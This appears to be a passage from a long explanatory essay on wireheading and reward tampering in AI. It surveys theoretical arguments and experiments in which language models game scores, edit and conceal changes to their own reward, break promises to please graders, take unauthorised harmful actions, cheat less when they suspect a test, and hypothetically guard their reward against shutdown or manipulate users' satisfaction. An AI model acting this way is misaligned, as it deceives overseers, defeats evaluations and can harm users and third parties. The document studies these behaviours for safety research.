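Cohen's lower estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, 39%, is much less secure than the argument about signals. The estimate depends on personal guesses about future laws, whether anyone manages to stop dangerous projects, and what kinds of agent people will build. The argument about signals doesn't depend on those guesses, because it only covers what follows if someone builds an agent that fits its assumptions.

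Cohen disagrees with Everitt and Hutter about which kind of tampering to worry about. If designers give a planning agent its scoring rule as a known program, the agent does not need to learn a model of that rule. Without such a model, it would have no way to predict that an action could change the rule, so it would have no reason to try. Cohen therefore considers reward function tampering a phantom problem for such agents. The agent could still falsify the rule's input, so the delusion box remains a problem even if tampering with the settings in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is not.

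### Does training produce a reward maximiser?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects the premise that trained agents choose actions by expected reward. In many common training methods, reward strengthens whatever processes inside the agent led to the rewarded action, and those processes may have nothing to do with reward.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processes that recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Later the robot becomes capable enough to work out that the button controls its training. It could press the button itself, but it has never received reward for doing so, and pressing would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. If it chooses plans by how much rubbish they clear away, pressing the button is a bad plan.

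Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Some theorems show that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than a real agent could, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

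Turner grants that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that we can learn much about trained systems from AIXI. In the original 2022 argument, Turner asked why an agent would have any process concerned with reward that training could strengthen. Turner has since acknowledged a gap in this argument, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and may already have such processes. Turner now treats this as an empirical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with the grader.

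Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without pursuing reward. For example, an agent might have to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use the early attempts to find out what produces reward and the later ones to get more of it. An agent that learns this strategy could try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. Cohen also rejects comparisons with people, who mostly don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits. Evolution gave people many desires directly, so they are not pure reinforcement learners.

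The video games show that a very general agent needs to be able to investigate where reward comes from, but not that it will always prefer reward to what it has learned to pursue in familiar settings. A person can work hard for points in a game and lose interest in them when the game ends. Cohen's argument is strongest for agents that keep facing new tasks and have no way other than reward to tell what counts as success. Turner's is strongest for an agent that learns one stable task and has no opportunity to tamper with its reward while it is learning.

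### An agent that avoids temptation

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI systems that would learn somewhat like the brain, takes a position between the two. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he distinguishes the reward function, which scores what has happened, from the value function, which is the agent's learned estimate of how good a plan is. The agent uses the value function to decide what to do. Learning gradually brings the value function closer to the reward function, but the two can differ on something the agent has never tried.

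Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs. The brain's reward function would score a dose highly, but many people never take one because they foresee addiction and do not want it. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone or disulfiram, medicines that make opioids or alcohol less rewarding. In Byrnes's terms, they are changing their reward function to match their values, which is the reverse of wireheading.

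Byrnes therefore agrees with Turner that an agent can understand how to wirehead and still decide against it. But he sees wireheading as an attractor, because once an agent has tried it, the high reward updates the value function and the agent will want to do it again. For example, an agent that is rewarded whenever someone presses a red button may learn to want the button pressed without wanting to cut open the wall and short the wire behind it. If it shorted the wire once, though, it would learn to value that too.

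Foresight can keep an agent from trying to tamper with its reward, but the agent may also tamper by accident, before it can predict the effect. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, calls avoiding such experiences "deliberate incomplete exploration". This avoidance protects whatever the agent currently wants, good or bad. A robot that values a clean office might avoid the reward button to protect that goal, just as a robot with a harmful goal would avoid retraining. As long as the agent keeps learning from reward, its desires tend to move closer to the reward function, including any flaws in it.

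Brian Tomasik (2014) made a similar argument by asking when the agent evaluates a change. Suppose an agent could rewrite its code to report the maximum reward whatever happened. The rewrite would look perfect if the agent judged it by the number it would report afterwards, but terrible if the agent judged it by its present goals, because it would stop pursuing them. Tomasik called the argument speculative and had heard of AI systems that wireheaded anyway. Some of the agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper make the agent evaluate plans by its present goals.

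These arguments weaken the general claim that a capable trained agent will tamper with its reward, but they give little assurance that a particular agent won't. Whether it does depends on what it has learned to value, whether it has already tampered, and how much it goes on learning.

### When tampering doesn't pay

Even a true reward maximiser will do the task if tampering earns less reward. Designers might therefore limit the reward or make tampering risky, and these measures work better together.

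Suppose the reward can never exceed 1 and the agent already gets 0.9 from its task. If a failed attempt to tamper gets the agent switched off with no reward, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. If the reward has no limit, a tiny chance can be enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the 10^16 reward in *AIXIjs* would give an expected reward of about 10,000, far more than most tasks in such a grid would give.

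The risk also depends on the agent's ability. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently competent planner would plan around being switched off, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. It might hide its attempt until nobody could stop it. A 90% requirement that deters today's agent might not deter a better planner.

Limiting the reward does not necessarily keep a trained agent on its task, even if doing the task is the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested agents in DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward for finishing, but they also had three artificial needs, a little like hunger. They satisfied these by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening or closing the door. They gained reward when a need fell and lost reward when it grew. In some runs, Metoyer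 added an action that reset all three needs to zero.

An agent that never finishes the game can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it presses reset. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total level of need is the sum of their squares, which starts at 0.75. The reward from needs at each step is the fall in that total, so pressing reset at the start earns 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow, the agent loses reward, and pressing again at most wins back what it has lost.

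Finishing the game earns more reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the game and found a solution worth more than 0.75 in every one. The best policy uses the reset only once or twice and still reaches the goal. Yet with the reset available, only 2 of 80 training runs produced agents that reliably solved the game, compared with 71 of the same 80 without it. In a second game, the reset cut successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none.

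The agents ended training with nearly random policies rather than a clever way to maximise their reward, so the experiment doesn't show what an ideal reward maximiser would do. But it undermines the assumption that limiting a reward will make tampering harmless. In one comparison, agents did worse with the satisfaction signal than without it. With only the task reward, 11 of 20 runs solved the game, compared with 1 of 20 with the signal and the reset.

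A small penalty for each press changed the result, but only 3 of 20 runs solved the game when it was 0.01, compared with all 20 when it was 0.1. Metoyer could apply this penalty because the experiment had a single, clearly labelled tampering action. Tampering is harder to penalise when the designer doesn't know how an agent might do it.

### Idle or on guard?

If an agent took control of its reward, it might stop doing anything else. Tomasik expects this from simple reinforcement learners. A robot that seeks light might press itself against a light bulb forever. Such systems would "get stuck and accomplish little of importance", but they would not be especially dangerous.

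Cohen and Hutter expect the opposite from an advanced agent that plans far ahead. In an article for The Decoder, they imagine an agent whose reward depends on its camera seeing the number 1. Even after the agent controls what the camera sees, it can make the camera more likely to keep seeing a 1 by guarding against power cuts, broken parts and people who might intervene. Some risk always remains, so the agent always has a use for more energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as competition for resources, in which the agent leaves people without the energy they need to grow food.

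Capping the reward does not remove this incentive. If the maximum is 1 per step and the agent has a 99% chance of keeping it, the agent can still gain by raising the chance to 99.9%. The gain is small, but an agent with no other use for its resources gives up little by pursuing it.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion by considering an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only alternative to the original agent is a simpleton that sets its own reward to zero. The original agent can use the delusion box to get a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code survives. It therefore maximises its reward by preserving its code, and behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

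These predictions are mostly about different machines. Tomasik's robot has no model of a future in which someone might take it away from the light bulb. The agents that Cohen, Hutter, Ring and Orseau describe can still reason after they take control of their reward, and they count rewards far into the future. Tomasik thinks more sophisticated agents would generally avoid wireheading, rather than wirehead and sit still. Turner agrees that an ideal maximiser like AIXI would kill people to secure its reward, but disputes that training will produce one. An agent that counts only the next few minutes of reward would have much less reason to prepare a defence.

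Switching the agent off might not end the danger if it has had time to prepare. Cohen suggests that the agent could secretly start another program to protect its reward. That program could keep guarding the reward channel after people switched the agent off.

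## What trained AI systems have done with their rewards

Turner came to treat it as an empirical question whether training produces agents that care about reward, and experiments on trained systems have begun to answer it. The experiments cover three behaviours that news reports often call cheating: gaming a flawed score, altering the score itself, and choosing behaviour according to what the system believes the grader rewards. Researchers call the third reward-seeking. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, the CoastRunners boat gamed its score with no concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking system can behave well as long as its grader rewards the right things.

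### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reported what the company called the first known case of a language model progressing from mild gaming to reward tampering. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that offered increasingly blatant ways to cheat. Early on, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the part that set its reward. They never trained it in this last environment, so training had never rewarded such an edit.

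The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of them. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

The practice at cheating evidently led to the tampering, but it is less clear whether the model had learned to pursue reward or only that editing files is a good way to make work look better. The researchers also made tampering easier to consider than it would normally be by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. Anthropic made no claim about how often models then in use would tamper in realistic conditions.

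Adding the usual training for helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model out of flattery reduced tampering substantially, but not to zero. A developer who corrects only obvious gaming could therefore leave the model with some tendency to tamper.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* covers the opposite situation, in which the model controls its reward completely and gains from doing so every time. Its authors trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

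- **Control:** an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still sets the reward.
- **Self-grade:** the model's grade is the reward.

The paper first proves that an ideal learner would manipulate the measurement from the start. Suppose that manipulating always brings the maximum reward of 1, and that working on the task brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Let γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, be the weight the agent gives to each later step compared with the one before. Manipulating at every step is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − γ). Working on the task now and manipulating at every later step is worth at most r + γ / (1 − γ), so manipulating from the start is better by at least 1 − r. In the self-grade condition, the learner only has to give itself a 1.

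Llama came close to this when it summarised articles. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its average grade exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, but its grades were also about 0.55 too high in the honest condition, where they did not affect the reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20 with self-grading and little or none in the honest condition.

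The poor summaries are not very surprising, because nothing in the self-grade condition rewarded a good one. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can exploit the measure and keep some of its skill. Neither model had to discover how to control its reward, because the experimenters had made the grade part of its normal output. The experiment supports Byrnes's point that tampering reinforces itself once an agent has tried it, but it provides little evidence about how likely a model is to find such an opportunity by itself.

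### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds are nine small grid puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Some have both an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text and tested four language models on them. The models had to work out the goal from the grid and the available actions, because the researchers did not want to prompt them to recite safe behaviour described in their training data.

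The tomato-watering puzzle comes closest to wireheading. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which suggests that it sometimes falsified its own observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both. The highest possible observed reward is about 55, so GPT-5-mini exploited the bucket far less than it could have.

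In the Boat Race puzzle, which resembles CoastRunners, the agent is supposed to complete laps and gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. It had got stuck in a habit that happened to bring some reward, although the behaviour looks like gaming. It earned an observed reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1, so the loop was a poor way to raise even the flawed score.

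Another puzzle has a shortcut that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was again well above its hidden score, at 28.1 against 13.4. This gap shows that the reward was flawed, but it doesn't show that the model had noticed the flaw, because an agent trying to game the supervisor would have taken the longer route when watched.

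Withholding the goal also makes the results harder to interpret. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They argue that missing instructions are not the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without any. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so it mattered a good deal for the weaker one.

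Their training experiments give clearer evidence of gaming. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After training on Boat Race, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, because they were stepping back and forth on one arrow. The training method compared several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforced the ones with higher observed reward. Stepping back and forth earned more than wandering aimlessly, and no attempt ever completed a lap, so training could not reinforce completing laps.

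Çağatan and Zhao also tested remedies. On the puzzle with the supervisor, they gave credit for individual steps, prompted the models to explore, and let them see more of their past moves, but the models still settled on the shortcut. On Boat Race, a small bonus for more varied output did not stop the looping, and a larger one made the output incoherent. The budget ran out before the largest model's training on Boat Race had fully settled, so that model might have improved with more time.

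These results fit Turner's account of training, because the models could learn to game the score without representing a grader. A high hidden score can be just as misleading about a model's motives. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent will let itself be interrupted, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect and walked onto it.

### Measuring reward-seeking

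A model that does what users want may be trying to help them or to score well with the grader, and its behaviour will look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want. Its written reasoning doesn't reliably show which it is trying to do, because it can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that read the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading.

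In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, describe a way to separate the two motives. They change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour changes.

Telling a model what the grader rewards can change its answer. Researchers asked one version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but included what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Other models treated such information as a test and chose the answer they thought would make them look good. The researchers therefore instilled the belief about the grader through further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages, that presented it as true. The documents describe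 what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, because a model might otherwise imitate the behaviour it had read about.

One belief isn't enough, however. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers deal with this by training two copies of the model on opposite stories. Copy A learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer the longer alternative, a for-loop. Copy B learns the reverse. Then

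grader gap = (how often copy A uses comprehensions) − (how often copy B uses them)

If copy A uses them 80% of the time and copy B 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that favours users.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* first tests the method on models trained to please a known party. The researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the copy trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers' explanation is that the original model already favoured the grader and that this copy had learned its role least well. This seems plausible,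 since the training had moved the copy towards users, but it means that a change in the gap is better evidence than its size in a single model.

#### What changed while o3 was training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies to cover three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They measured the gaps on 14 sets of coding tasks.

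The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or the law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to any preferences it read about. The team also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend. The rise was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

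Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
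| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model broke its promise more often when it believed the grader rewards finishing than when it believed the grader rewards honesty, and this difference grew from 16 points to 78 by the late checkpoint. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour in the late checkpoint. Learning that the grader rewards finishing made little difference, because the checkpoint already broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. It may already have been acting as though finishing was what counted. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

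#### Models trained to hack

The team also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that this model had picked up reward hacking less strongly.

None of the comprehensions involved cheating. After learning to hack, the gpt-oss model was more willing to follow the grader's taste on a matter of style, which suggests it had learned something more general than a set of tricks. But hacking and following the grader's preferences need not go together. A model may learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may decide that honest work will score best.

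### What this means for Turner's objection

Turner objected that trained agents need not care about reward itself. The o3 results show that in at least one large training run, behaviour came to depend more and more on beliefs about the grader, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that training will leave language models indifferent to reward. Turner's more basic point, that a model can collect a great deal of reward without seeking it, still stands. For this reason, the paper calls a model reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on that representation.

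The results don't show that o3 was a reward maximiser of the kind that Cohen and Hutter describe. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. They also measure obedience to a grader whose preferences are fixed, and a model that obeys such a grader would not necessarily tamper with its rewards. The evidence supports a partial version of the first of the four premises, that the agent chooses actions by expected reward. The researchers didn't test whether the model would find a way to change its reward process or expect to gain from doing so.

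It is also unclear how much of this survives later training. The released o3 had been through safety training that the checkpoints had not. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, compared the late checkpoint with the released version. In the test with the falsified reports, misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and written reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had adopted better reasons for behaving well or had merely stopped writing the old ones down. In a test with an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

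### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid published evidence that learning to cheat on coding tests can affect a model's behaviour beyond coding. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises their finding that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more in situations unlike those they had trained on.

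Training can also spread hacking to new tasks. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 on examples of hacking that did only minor harm. On unseen tasks where hacking would do more harm, its rate of hacking rose from 28% to 78%. The model learned by imitating examples rather than from reward, so the result shows how far hacking can spread but not how a model first learns it.

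Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026 with a much larger experiment. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent hacking. In simulations, the resulting model took harmful and unauthorised actions to get a high score and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before the training, the same model never carried out unauthorised attacks in those simulations. The trained model often expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader in its written reasoning.

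Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the reward maximiser of the theoretical argument, but the model appeared aligned when no grader was evident and misbehaviour would not bring a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to get reward beyond the current episode, so it would have little reason to guard its reward against distant threats. It was still dangerous within a task, and because it behaved well elsewhere, ordinary tests for misalignment could easily miss the problem.

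Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible contributor to such incidents. They showed that it can produce similar behaviour in simulations, but this is not direct evidence of what led OpenAI's agents to behave this way.

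Concern with the grader does not seem to be enough to cause this kind of spread. OpenAI's analysis of o3 found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare while reasoning about reward increased during training. The researchers also gave the model some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study and found no misbehaviour. The wider misbehaviour may depend on a model hacking successfully during training.

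### Models that were slow to learn hacking

Some researchers have had trouble getting models to hack at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw in the programs that check the answers. Each problem also has a secure checker. The number of extra answers the flawed checker accepts is a rough measure of hacking. It is rough because some flawed checkers also accept honest attempts that contain bugs.

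EleutherAI, a research group, trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the flawed checkers. Although the researchers varied the mix of flaws, the training settings and the number of attempts, hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless they told the models to look for hacks. In one typical run, hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, so most of the improvement did not come from hacking.

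They then gave larger models worked examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, each found about 35% of the flaws. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen less than 5%, so GPT-OSS was much more inclined to hack even though the two were about equally able to.

This is good evidence that a flawed score does not by itself make a model learn to game it, at least within the amount of training that a small group can afford. It also suggests that a model's earlier training strongly affects whether it learns to do so. Before anyone trained them to hack, gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader by 33 points and Kimi by only 2. A leaning like this might explain why GPT-OSS learned to hack so readily, although EleutherAI did not measure it.

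### How often current models cheat

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to cheat far less than most others. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results on reward hacking for 20 models. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. These are some of the results:

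| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

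Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the top few models is uncertain. The gap between those models and the bottom two is much too large to be due to sampling error. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gray Swan's rates combine tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That was a poor way to do the job but not wireheading, so a rate of 4.1% does not mean that a model tampers with its reward in one run out of 25.

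Other tests have produced very different figures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. Cheating is more common on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when the models had no instruction against it. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Instructions not to cheat, with explicit consequences, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

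A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model cheats less when it believes its behaviour is being measured, it is acting as a reward-seeker would, and its benchmark score would underestimate how often it cheats when it sees no sign of a test.

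## Producing satisfaction directly in the user

Programs graded most of the models that cheated on coding tests, so those models could raise their scores only by exploiting or altering software. If an AI system's reward depends on how satisfied its user is, the user is the grader, and her moods, beliefs and wishes become part of the reward process. The system can then raise its reward by changing them. This can amount to feedback tampering even if the system never touches the software.

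Suppose the woman who does the crossword rates each evening from 1 to 10, and her rating is the assistant's reward. The assistant could raise the rating without helping her in at least four ways. From the crudest to the subtlest, it could:

- give her a drug, or current through an electrode, that makes her content whatever happens
- tell her that she solves puzzles brilliantly
- persuade her that half a grid is as much as anyone can expect on a weekday
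- change her tastes until she prefers the easy puzzles it can supply every night

The drug and the electrode require access to her body, but the other methods require only conversation. Those methods are also harder to condemn, because good friends praise people, temper their expectations and introduce them to new pleasures too. A change in her tastes would be the hardest to detect, because she would be getting exactly the evening she now wanted and her rating would be sincere.

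### An AI told to make people happy

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AI that values human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes a further objection from Yudkowsky, made in an email exchange, that a euphoria drug would satisfy the same goal.

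Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine could surely tell a smiley face from a smiling person. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling them apart is easy, but the AI must also decide whether both count as smiles. Its training photographs might show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles would then classify every photograph the same way as a rule that excludes them. People exclude them because they know why they wanted smiles, and the photographs don't contain that information.

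Yudkowsky thinks an AI built to produce smiles could go wrong even if it had a perfect concept of a smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design would seem to work, but once it was powerful, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

An article from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, summarises a similar story from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI with the goal of making people smile finds a new shortcut each time its programmers correct it. At first it paralyses people's facial muscles. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

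Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the problem is giving machines fixed objectives at all. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that a very competent machine and people who can't completely specify what they want are enough for a catastrophe. Russell also warns that a machine built to satisfy preferences may change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's 2019 book, compares this to advertising and recommendation engines, and repeats Russell's question of whether someone who prefers A to B would ever choose to start preferring B.

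These stories assume that an AI maximises a single fixed target, which matches people's wishes only in the cases its designers thought of. They also assume that the AI becomes powerful enough to reach other cases before anyone can correct it.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds it incoherent to call a machine superintelligent if it plans to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains so that they are happiest sitting in bottles. We would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and Loosemore argues that it would treat its programmers' horrified protests as evidence that it had. Designers could also add code that checks each plan against what they said they intended. Yudkowsky worries that an AI told to make its programmers satisfied with its code might rewire the programmers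 instead, but Loosemore asks why it would do that without checking with them first.

Bostrom replies that the AI may understand what its programmers meant. If its final goal is to make people happy, it has a reason to learn what they meant, so that it can pretend to care about that until nobody can stop it. This answers the part of Loosemore's objection about misunderstanding, since protests can correct a mistaken belief but not a goal of maximising a number. Loosemore has a stronger case when he doubts that every advanced AI will be built around such a goal. That question is close to the dispute between Turner and Cohen over what training produces, and these thought experiments can't settle it.

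Filling the galaxy with smiley faces would make nobody happy, so everyone can agree that it would be a failure. Putting electrodes in people's brains is harder to fault because it might give them real and lasting pleasure, so we need an argument to explain what is wrong with it.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know that you are in a tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. Nozick expects readers to refuse, and gives three reasons:

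- We want to do certain things, and not only to have the experience of doing them.
- We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor witty.
- The machine confines us to a world that people made, and cuts us off from any deeper reality.

Nozick then imagines two more machines to make up for what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine could first turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be, and a result machine could produce in the world whatever effects you would have produced. He still finds "their living of our lives for us" disturbing.

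Nozick returned to the machine in a 1989 book and added the example of a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family. The critics who praise him sneer behind his back, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few of us would wish this life on our children, however pleasant it felt. A flattering chatbot could do something closer to this than to the tank, since the deception requires only people or machines that tell him what he wants to hear.

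Nozick argues against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself. Crisp adds, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, that for a hedonist, pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. A hedonist must therefore say that two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good for the people who live them. On this view, a person in the tank loses nothing of value by being there, so the reluctance to plug in needs some other explanation.

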